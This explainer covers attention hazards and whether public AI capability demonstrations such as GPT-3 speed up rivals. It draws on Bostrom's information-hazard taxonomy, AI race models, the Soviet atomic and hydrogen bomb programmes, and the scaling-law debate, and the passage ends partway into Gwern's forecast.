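# Attention hazards and the worry that announcing AI capabilities speeds up rivals

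## What is an attention hazard?

An attention hazard is a risk that someone creates by drawing attention to ideas or data that were already public. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the term refers to the worry that publicity about a capability will speed up rivals. Suppose a company demonstrates a new model but publishes nothing about its architecture, data, training procedure or code. A second company had planned to spend the next two years on something else. Its managers learn from the demo that such a model is worth building, and they move money and engineers onto one of their own, though they still don't know how the first company did it. They may finish a year sooner than they otherwise would have.

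A few terms recur in this argument. A capability demonstration is any paper, product, demo or announcement that publicly shows what an AI system can do. A rival is another organisation able, or nearly able, to build a comparable system. A timeline is the time until one developer, or anyone at all, reaches a given level of capability. Acceleration is how much sooner a later development happens because of an event than it would have happened otherwise. Most of the difficulty in the argument comes from that comparison, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the event.

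### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm. He defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the actual or possible spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Part of his catalogue sorts these hazards by what passes from one party to another.

What Bostrom called a data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can come from a general idea without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be enough for a well-prepared developer, who can work out the rest alone. An attention hazard need not give the audience any new data or ideas. All the information may already be in the open literature, but drawing attention to it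 still raises the risk.

Bostrom includes the third category because there are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to find out which would work best. Anyone who singles out a few potent options makes that search easier. If a country's public discussion of defence focuses on viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary.

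Like Bostrom's adversary, who is looking for a way to do damage, an AI company choosing its next project has to search, in its case for research that will repay the investment. A rival's success narrows the company's options in much the same way. It narrows them less if the company was seriously considering only a few, and a well-informed laboratory may already have been down to two or three.

### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

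The best-known case outside AI is al-Qaeda's interest in chemical and biological weapons. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, that the weapons were extremely dangerous, yet the group had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its repeated talk of how easily people could make them from common materials. He attached a reading list that included articles from *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The programme began the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna for the Combating Terrorism Center, reproduces the message. It came from one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of 2001. The seller said they came from Atif's office.

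This fits Bostrom's category closely. The literature was open, and by al-Zawahiri's own account the enemy had been thinking about such weapons since before the First World War, but the weapons had become more salient. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the trigger may have been a television appearance in November 1997, when William Cohen, then US defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

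Publicity about American concern over bioterrorism probably steered al-Qaeda's existing ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction towards one type of weapon. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) goes further, stating without qualification that this concern prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. But George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Osama bin Laden had also called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, before the memo, and Harmouch (2026) describes the ambition as longstanding.

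It also did not produce a weapon. The microbiologist whom al-Zawahiri first recruited never obtained a pathogenic strain and complained about money, and al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory in Kandahar when the invasion came. The group learned where to look from the attention but gained none of the means to make a weapon. An AI rival, by definition, already has most of the means. This difference makes the case a weaker precedent, but also a more worrying one, because attention could help a rival more than it helped al-Qaeda.

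In a second example from Lewis and colleagues, the signal was a ban. When the Geneva protocols publicly repudiated biological weapons, Japan inferred that Western powers thought such weapons useful and began developing its own. Lewis and colleagues also argue that the size of a hazard depends on the audience. Publicity about something easy to discover adds little if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, since they probably know it already or soon will. A large number of unskilled misusers may benefit more, because the publicity could get them past an obstacle they could not have overcome alone. Leading AI developers look much more like the skilled group, so anyone who argues that publicity speeds them up has to explain what knowledge they lacked.

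### Which hazard is a capability demonstration?

Writers on AI often use "attention hazard" for any case in which one laboratory's result spurs another. Bostrom uses the term more narrowly, for hazards that concern what people already know. He discusses "the mere demonstration that something (such as a nuclear bomb) is possible" under idea hazards, because proof of possibility is new information.

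The same demo can be an idea hazard for one rival and an attention hazard for another. If researchers at one company believed that the result was ten years off, or that the whole approach was a dead end, the demo teaches them something new and is an idea hazard. Researchers at another company may have read the same papers as the developer and expected the result, but never persuaded anyone to fund an attempt. For them the demo is an attention hazard because it makes a known possibility a top priority. Both descriptions often hold within a single firm, where the engineers knew and the board did not. Bostrom puts "known" in quotation marks in his definition, which is apt because a possibility can be in print for years without anyone who controls a budget taking it seriously.

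Bostrom does not strictly separate attention hazards from idea hazards. When he imagines a government that sees another country's surveillance system as an inspiring precedent for its own, he refers the reader to both. Perhaps the paper's closest historical parallel to the worry about AI is the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik 1, to which the United States responded with the Apollo project. Bostrom puts this example in a third category, embarrassment, because the launch challenged the American claim to technological superiority.

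An attention hazard can last longer than an idea hazard. After the first convincing demonstration that something can be done, a second adds little to what rivals know about whether it is possible. But further discussion can still draw attention to it, and Bostrom warns against assuming that discussing an already public idea is harmless, since each new mention can make the idea more prominent. The two hazards also differ in how much they can speed up a rival. An idea hazard saves at most the time the rival would have needed to learn by some other route that the thing was possible, while an attention hazard saves at most the time before the rival would have taken the known possibility seriously anyway, which may be a matter of weeks.

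### A lost lead and lost time

Neither category specifies who is harmed, but Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects, and one of those types describes the developer's own problem. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor will gain strength from some information and so weaken our position. The competitor need not be hostile. In Bostrom's example, a job applicant loses the post because another candidate knew more. A company that spurs a rival into action by showing its model suffers this type of harm.

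AI safety researchers mostly have a different harm in mind. Bostrom's nearest term is development hazard, where progress in some field has bad consequences that do not depend on any particular competition. He acknowledges that the border between this and competitive harm is vague, and that one technology can pose both risks. To illustrate the difference, suppose one laboratory would reach a dangerous level of capability in four years and its rival in seven. If a demo sets off a rush that brings both dates forward by a year, the leader keeps its three-year lead, but the world has a year less to prepare. Bostrom makes a similar point about military technology, where a leader that innovates faster may only speed up both sides. If the demo instead speeds up only the rival, by two years, the dangerous capability arrives no earlier, but the leader's margin falls from three years to one.

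That second outcome can harm everyone, not only the developer. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considers a developer that needs six more months to build and test controls after its AI otherwise works. It can take that time if it has a wide lead, but in a tight race the delay may let a less careful team finish first. The paper also covers the simpler worry that faster development leaves less time to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI and less time for institutions to adapt. Bostrom rated this speed effect as relatively weak because he expected a little more openness to have only a modest influence on the pace of AI. He was more worried about the tighter race. Most of that analysis concerns sharing code and science. He thought openness about capabilities alone had mixed effects, because it helps society plan but makes racing worse in some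 models.

One such model is his own, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race, so precautions slow a team down. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model also includes the enmity between teams, which determines how much each minds losing. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

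With two teams, maximal enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give these risks:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0 |
| Their own capability only | 1 in 3 |
| Everyone's capability | 5 in 12 |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking fewer safety precautions. When all capabilities are public, the top team can be only as safe as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a close runner-up forces it to take risks. A capability demonstration roughly resembles the step from the second row to the third, which in this example raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. The paper calls this effect an information hazard. Even within the model, though, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

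A later analysis, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, disclosure mainly shows teams how far apart they are, so they compete less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites recent work by Fudenberg and Koh that also favours disclosure. In their model of two firms that share a risk of disaster, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether a demonstration raises the shared risk.

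Writers closer to practice tend to assume that it does. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that if a developer shares test results before releasing a model, competitors may learn what is coming, rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), announcements of breakthroughs put competitors under pressure to respond quickly, often at the expense of planned safety evaluations. In both accounts, harm can occur even if the underlying capability is developed no sooner, because a rival may already have a model ready and test it less before release.

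The developer that decides whether to hold the demo feels these harms unequally. It loses some of its own lead, which it can weigh against the customers, recruits and investors that publicity brings, but a riskier race mostly harms other people.

### Two limits of Bostrom's paper

Bostrom restricted his subject to true information because he thought the dangers of falsehood were mostly obvious. False hype therefore falls outside his definition. If a company fakes a demo and a rival doubles its research budget in response, the acceleration may be just as real, but the demo is not an information hazard in his sense. Many announcements combine a genuine result with an inflated account of its reliability, and his term covers only the genuine part.

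Bostrom also declined to estimate how common or serious such harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. Calling something an information hazard means only that it carries a risk. *What are information hazards*, an explainer written for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard was in many cases to do nothing, and he observed that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire.

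## How can seeing a result speed up a rival that learns nothing about the method?

Before a company can build an AI system, someone has to choose the project, fund it and hire people to do it. A competitor's public result can change each of these decisions even if it reveals nothing about the method. Some of these effects occur only if the company's decision-makers had thought success unlikely, while others occur even if they had expected the result.

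### From a result to a decision

Seeing a working system narrows a rival's search, because the rival's researchers can stop asking whether such a system is possible and concentrate on how to build it. If the demo reveals nothing about the method, it narrows only the choice of goal. In practice, observers also know the developer's earlier papers and whom it has hired, so they can often guess the general approach. None of this helps a rival that had already settled on the same goal and approach.

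The result also raises the rival's estimate of its own chance of success, because it removes the doubt about whether the thing could be done at all. The rival still has doubts about its own competence, so it remains short of certain. If it already put its chances at 95 per cent, the estimate can barely rise.

Even so, an engineer may be sure that something will work but have no way to prove it to a finance director. A competitor's product is evidence that the director can judge without following the technical argument, so it can speed up a rival even if the director is the only one it surprises.

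Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made such an argument in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), an email that became public through an American antitrust case against Google. He told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the co-founder, that he had been "highly dismissive" while AI laboratories competed at games. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. His evidence came from products and included a ten-point jump in one measure of how well Google Search answered questions. Nadella copied in the chief financial officer and replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year, according to *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024).

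Nadella's wording suggests that he already favoured the deal, so the email may have helped him win over colleagues more than it changed his mind. The money also went to one of the laboratories whose work had alarmed Scott, so Microsoft's reaction strengthened a leader as well as a follower. Microsoft also already had the method. It had what Scott called the template for BERT, a Google language model, but still needed about six months to train the large version because its infrastructure was inadequate. Executives might have built that infrastructure sooner if they had been convinced earlier, but once convinced in 2019, they still needed time to build it.

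A demo can also help a rival by persuading investors and potential recruits. A start-up may have believed in an approach for years but failed to raise money for it. After a competitor's demo, investors return its calls and graduates apply for its jobs, even though the start-up itself has learned nothing new about whether the approach is feasible. The size of this effect is hard to predict, because the developer that gave the demo also attracts investors and recruits, and newly funded companies will bid against one another for the same chips and engineers, so a particular rival could end up with fewer of both.

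Finally, a result makes delay look worse, even to a rival that never doubted the thing was possible, because the rival learns that somebody else has got there or soon will. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give the example of Sputnik 1. The American government knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had put little emphasis on speed in the American programme. After the Soviet launch in October 1957 he gave the delayed Vanguard project new priority, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. American engineers must have done most of the work beforehand, since nobody develops a satellite and a launcher from nothing in that time.

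A country that fears falling behind can speed up even in response to a bluff. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe the missile race that followed, in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

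### An invented example

Suppose a project costs a rival $50 million and is worth $300 million if it works and nothing if it fails. Starting pays once the chance of success exceeds 50/300, or about 16.7 per cent. The rival's managers now put the chance at 10 per cent. Ordinary research papers raise their estimate by one percentage point a month, so they would start in month 7, when it passes the threshold. If a competitor's announcement raises the estimate to 60 per cent today, they start today, seven months earlier.

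Now suppose the chips they need arrive only in month 5. The announcement then saves two months, because the managers cannot act on it until month 5 and would have been confident by month 7 anyway. More generally, if ordinary evidence would convince them in month C and the resources arrive in month R, an announcement that convinces them at once saves C − R months, or nothing if R is later than C. All the figures in the table are invented.

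| Change to the example | Start without the announcement | Start with it | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 7 | At once | 7 |
| Chips arrive in month 5 | Month 7 | Month 5 | 2 |
| Chips arrive in month 9 | Month 9 | Month 9 | 0 |
| Managers already estimate 17 per cent | At once | At once | 0 |
| Announcement leaves the estimate alone but threatens $100 million of existing business | Month 7 | Month 3 | 4 |

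The last row shows a rival that the result did not surprise. A successful project would now also save the threatened $100 million, so it would be worth $400 million, and the managers need only a 12.5 per cent chance of success to justify it. Ordinary papers raise their estimate above that in month 3.

How much time an announcement saves a rival depends heavily on how fast ordinary evidence accumulates. If papers raised the estimate by three points a month instead of one, the managers would start in month 3 without any announcement, so an announcement could save them at most three months. In a field where everyone publishes and results come quickly, a single demo can save less time.

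The example also oversimplifies by treating the arrival of the chips as fixed. The project's expected profit is $1 million at 17 per cent and $130 million at 60 per cent. Managers who expect to make $130 million can afford to pay a supplier for early delivery. Greater confidence can therefore ease a shortage of resources, though only if somebody has chips to sell. An earlier start also does not guarantee an equally early finish, since a team that starts later may work with cheaper hardware and better published techniques.

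### Discouraged rivals and careless ones

A competitor's success can also persuade a rival to give up. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, study races in which nobody knows at first whether the project is feasible. Participants learn from one another's progress that it can be done, but those who discover that they are far behind may stop trying. In the invented example, if the competitor takes most of the customers, success might be worth only $60 million to the rival. The rival would then need a chance of success above 83 per cent, so at 60 per cent it stays out. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) mentions economic research in which firms disclose their progress to signal strength or to drive out risk-averse competitors. It also cites earlier models in which firms compete hardest when they are close together. A demo should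 therefore speed up a close rival more reliably than a distant one.

A near rival may also cut corners on safety. "Racing to the Precipice", by Armstrong and colleagues, models this risk. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities raised the chance of disaster for two bitter enemies from 33 to 42 per cent. That result depends on strong assumptions. Every capability from zero to the maximum μ is equally likely, all teams feel the same enmity, e, and luck plays no part in who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where none could do better by changing its own safety level alone.

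When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a ceiling of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak teams, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which seldom happens when capabilities vary widely. With public knowledge, the danger arises when the top two teams are close, which happens more often.

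The ranking reverses for two teams with enmity and μ both at 0.5. The formulas then give a 78 per cent chance of disaster when capabilities are private and 67 per cent when they are public.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the model's safest condition, in which teams do not know even their own capability. They reasoned that organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. A convincing demo would reduce that ignorance for everyone who saw it. In the two-team example, learning one's own capability adds more to the risk than learning the other team's.

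The model doesn't measure speed, because it has no timeline and no team in it decides whether or when to start. But it can be used to estimate how the risk changes if publicity brings in new competitors. With capabilities public, enmity of 1 and μ of 2, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent for two teams, 53 per cent for three and 67 per cent for five. Adding a third team raises the risk more than revealing the first two teams' capabilities to each other. However, the model gives a newcomer the same odds of being strong as every other team. A company that starts only after seeing a demo will usually begin behind, so these figures probably overstate the danger from late entrants.

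### Why a leader might go slowly

If results speed up followers, a leader may gain less from its own progress than it expects. Bostrom argues that in military technology, how fast secrets leak may depend on the size of the lead, so a country that expects its discoveries to leak eventually may not be able to stay a few steps ahead by making new ones. Perhaps weapons come in generations, and nobody can keep a secret for more than about one generation beyond the enemy's level. A leader that introduces generations faster would then still be only one generation ahead, and both countries would arrive sooner at weapons that make war more destructive.

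Suppose the leader introduces a new generation of weapons every four years and the follower is always one generation behind, so the leader has a four-year lead. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower keeps up, the lead is still one generation but lasts only two years, and the leader introduces six generations in twelve years instead of three.

Bostrom adds that the sequence of possible weapons may end. Once the leader has nothing important left to invent, everyone else catches up. He suggests that the hydrogen bomb may be near that end point for weapons of mass destruction meant as deterrents. A country that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible might therefore advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

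The argument applies to a country that is already far superior and faces little serious threat. It fails if the follower is advancing on its own, because a leader that slows down then loses its lead. It also covers every kind of leak, including stolen blueprints. A demo that reveals no method could leak only through ideas and attention, and that leakage plausibly increases with the size of the lead. A rival learns more from a result two generations beyond what it thought possible than from a small improvement. But a rival that far behind may lack the means to act on what it has seen.

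### Wiener's secret and the Soviet bomb

The favourite precedent for this argument is the atomic bomb. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared scientific discovery to breaking a code. The most valuable thing a codebreaker can know is that the message is not gibberish, and a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is likewise already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener argued that the one secret the United States might have kept about the bomb was that it could be built, and that it revealed this secret by using one. Other countries would then need "merely a few years" to build their own. Gwern later quoted this passage in *The Scaling Hypothesis* when discussing GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020 and that became the main AI example.

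Wiener's book was first published in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, so "a few years" was hardly a prediction. The Soviet record shows how much of that time the secret explains.

Soviet physicists knew before Hiroshima that a bomb might be possible. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway describes papers on nuclear chain reactions that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton wrote from 1939 onwards. In 1941 they calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. That October a Soviet agent sent Moscow a British committee's secret report, which judged that a bomb was feasible and estimated how long it would take. Nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence service, suspected a trap. According to The New York Review of Books, the physicist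 Georgy Flyorov noticed that nuclear papers had disappeared from American journals, drew his own conclusion, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. In September 1942 Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

The Soviet bomb project was still small in early 1945, when Holloway estimates it employed about a thousand people at most. In May its leaders asked for only 400 more for the main laboratory, though Soviet spies had by then supplied a great deal of information about the American project. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who recalled that Beria had suspected disinformation "from the beginning" and thought the enemy might be trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending enormous sums on work "which had no future".

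The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree that made building an atomic bomb a top priority of the Soviet state. "Ask for whatever you like," he told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, mostly in mining, prospecting and construction.

This part of the story fits the argument well. Like the sceptical executive, Beria had confidential reports that he could not check and a reason to distrust whoever had sent them, but he could not dismiss a destroyed city as disinformation. The Soviet leadership acted within a fortnight of the public result, after responding only a little to nearly four years of secret evidence that a bomb was feasible.

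Besides proving that a bomb would work, Hiroshima showed how destructive the weapon was and that the United States was willing to use it. According to Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's view, Stalin saw more danger in the American monopoly than in the bomb itself, and would have wanted his own even if the Americans had kept him informed. The war also ended in the same weeks, which freed people and money that the army had been using. Nobody can say how large the August expansion would have been if the war had ended and the Soviets had known a bomb would work but had not felt threatened, or if the war had ended with neither the proof nor the threat.

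There is less support for the claim that knowing something is possible is half the work. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, says the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first bombs, took three and a half years. The Soviet crash programme took four, from August 1945 to the test of 29 August 1949, although its scientists had a head start in the physics and knew much more than that a bomb was possible. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria received a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb in October 1945, and the first Soviet bomb used that design. Gordin adds that no country since has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, though all of them knew it was possible.

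The comparison is unfair to the Soviet Union, which was poorer and had lost some 26 million people in the war. But in Gordin's account, industry, and above all the supply of uranium, delayed the Soviets more than the physics did. An American-led trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium supply, and in August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough. Wiener had based his "few years" on scientific talent and *existing* laboratories, which he thought were widespread, but the work also required mines, reactors and separation plants, which were not. Even if he was right that seeing the result solves half of the scientist's problem, the science was the smaller part of the work.

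A shortage of uranium held up the Soviet bomb, much as the late chips held up the project in the invented example. Nobody had prospected seriously before the bomb became a priority. Once it did, the Soviet Union sent tens of thousands of people to search, and in 1946 they found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Hiroshima had convinced Stalin that the bomb was worth having, and he had the power to relieve the shortage. Few companies could relieve a shortage of chips in the same way.

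Espionage further weakens the Soviet bomb as a precedent for a demo that withholds the method. Holloway reports that without intelligence the Soviet Union would probably have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which would mean that spying saved two or three years. He gives no similar figure for Hiroshima, saying only that the work would have gone more slowly without it and the intelligence. Such counterfactual estimates deserve some suspicion. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and knew more about it than anyone, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Gordin finds that people with less access to secrets generally guessed better, and that almost everyone overestimated the time needed.

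A less famous episode isolates the effect of an announcement better. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb. Beria was busy with the coming test of the atomic bomb, and according to Holloway he still had not acted on the recommendation by the end of January 1950, five months after that test succeeded. Then President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. As soon as the news appeared, Beria asked Kurchatov and others to draft decrees, and Stalin signed them around 24 February. In his covering letter, Beria called the weapon difficult and very expensive but necessary, because the enemy was going to have it.

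Truman's announcement made the Soviet hydrogen bomb project a higher priority without revealing a method. It did not even prove that a hydrogen bomb would work, since nobody had built one. Soviet physicists already thought that it probably would, and they had been studying designs since 1948, when the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on earlier American ideas. Even in this case, it is uncertain how many months the announcement saved. With the atomic test behind him, Beria might have returned to the recommendation in March 1950 anyway, or left it for another year.

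## Why did GPT-3 turn the worry into a live dispute?

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model about 117 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2, but nearly the same in design. Several other laboratories had the money, the chips and most of the knowledge to build something like it. If they had held back only because they doubted that a much larger model would be worth building, GPT-3 might have removed that doubt. People worried about AI safety were soon arguing over whether it had.

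Their argument centred on the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple neural networks grow steadily more capable as model size, data and compute (processing power) increase. In the strong version, which the independent writer Gwern Branwen set out in his essay on GPT-3, once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge without anyone designing it. Under a weaker version, which he attributed to Google's laboratory DeepMind, size matters a great deal but researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece. A laboratory that holds the strong view therefore has reason to spend its next million dollars on chips rather than on the researchers it would need under the weak view.

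### What the scaling laws predicted

The best evidence for the hypothesis before GPT-3 came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and measured how well each predicted text. The models ranged from 768 parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, to 1.5 billion, about as many as GPT-2.

They measured each model's loss. A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30, and a better model would have a lower loss.

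The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. For a model with N parameters and plenty of training data, the fitted formula was:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

It gives these predictions for three models of the time:

| Model | Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10 per cent |
| Microsoft's Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 1.92 | 15 per cent |
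| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1.60 | 20 per cent |

By this formula, the loss falls by 30 per cent from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The real improvement was probably a little smaller, because the formula assumes longer training than OpenAI gave GPT-3. Gwern estimated GPT-3's loss at 1.73, which is about a quarter lower than the GPT-2 figure he used when both are in the same units. He thought the loss had halved because he compared a GPT-2 figure in bits with a GPT-3 figure in natural logarithms.

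Each doubling of the model's size lowers the loss by only 5 per cent, so halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. But a manager could predict the gain before paying for it, which is seldom true of research. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2020, later told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". He said that telling researchers to come up with something is a much harder way to invest.

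Kaplan and colleagues also worked out that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice.

The same paper also gave a cautious rival reasons to wait. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the curves, so they could not tell when to trust them. Two of their formulas contradicted each other at very large scales, so they expected the predictions to fail at or before roughly a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, though either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. (A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second.) *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, still describes scaling laws as local empirical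 models, not universal theorems. Kaplan and colleagues also did not know whether a lower loss would make a model more useful. In January 2020, then, a rival's managers had good evidence that larger models would predict text better, but much less evidence that customers would notice the improvement.

### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 extended the test to a model more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report that it had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every input. They kept GPT-2's architecture except for how some layers attend to earlier text, and called their approach "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60 per cent of the training mix. The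 loss stayed close to the predicted curve as compute grew by about another hundredfold.

More surprisingly, when given a few examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, GPT-3 could often continue the pattern without further training. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4 per cent with examples, against a previous best of 68.0. Earlier in 2020, other researchers had concluded from the small gain on that test from doubling a model's size that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward", but Brown and colleagues quoted them and disagreed.

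Sceptics could still find support in GPT-3's results. On a set of real questions people had asked, it scored 29.9 per cent, while a specially trained system that could look up documents scored 44.5. GPT-3 also did poorly at judging whether one sentence followed from another. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up from May 2022, Gwern recalled that the early consensus had been "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper".

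Gwern was on the other side of that argument, but the result surprised him too, because he had expected the gains to shrink by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was therefore new information even to a sympathetic reader of the scaling papers. That makes it partly an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, though it also drew attention to a known approach.

The GPT-3 paper gave the number of layers, the batch sizes, the learning rates and the mixture of data, so GPT-3 is not a clean example of a demonstration that conceals the method. A well-informed rival could already have guessed most of these details from GPT-2 and the scaling laws, so it mainly learned that the method had worked. The paper did not give a rival everything it needed. Gwern thought competitors could copy the model fairly easily, but warned them never to underestimate the "tweaking and special sauce" involved.

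The GPT-3 paper attracted little attention on its own. By Gwern's account, OpenAI published it without a blog post or media campaign, and most researchers who commented were dismissive. Public interest came that summer, when OpenAI gave some outside developers access through an API, which let their programs send text to the model and receive its replies. The developers posted what they had made, and people who would never have read a table of benchmark scores could see GPT-3 write working computer code.

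### Conviction and money

Gwern opened his discussion of GPT-3's rivals with a remark Sutskever made in an interview. Sutskever said the ideas behind deep learning were all there, but the field had lacked data and compute. Once it had those, it still needed "conviction" that the existing ingredients would work if someone combined them on a large scale.

Sutskever was explaining why neural networks took off in the early 2010s, years before GPT-3. He thought it had been rational to ignore them until they succeeded on tests hard enough to settle the argument, because before then they had not been the best method for almost anything. If he was right, a field can have the means to do something but fail to do it because people don't believe it will work, until a public result convinces them. People who worried that GPT-3 would speed up rivals expected this to happen again.

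Google looked like the obvious candidate. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. According to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, the Google co-founder acknowledged in December 2025 that the company had "underinvested" after publishing the Transformer paper and "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute", while OpenAI pursued the idea.

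Another reason Brin gave was that Google had been afraid to release chatbots because they say foolish things. GPT-3 did little to remove that fear, since its mistakes were public. Brin also gave his account from memory five years after GPT-3, and people's memories of what they had believed about scaling changed quickly. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, by the end of 2020 researchers were hurrying to say they had predicted GPT-3 all along.

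If Google lacked only the belief, the announcement of GPT-3 could have saved it a lot of time. Google already had data centres full of suitable chips, whereas Stalin had no uranium in August 1945 and so could not build a bomb right away, even knowing that one would work.

OpenAI, by contrast, believed in scaling but needed other people's money. Gwern attributed its boldness partly to its weak position. It could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by staking everything on a different one. DeepMind had much more to lose from changing course, since it had a secure budget, a large staff and a decade of work on its own research programme. The apparent difference in conviction may therefore have been partly a difference in incentives. DeepMind's managers could have believed everything in the GPT-3 paper and still preferred to carry on as they were.

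### Gwern's forecast

Gwern asked whether "any organization" would "treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment" and invest aggressively in scaling. He thought the limit on scaling was "less hardware than human". Google's two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the equipment, budgets and staff, but in his view they lacked a vision.

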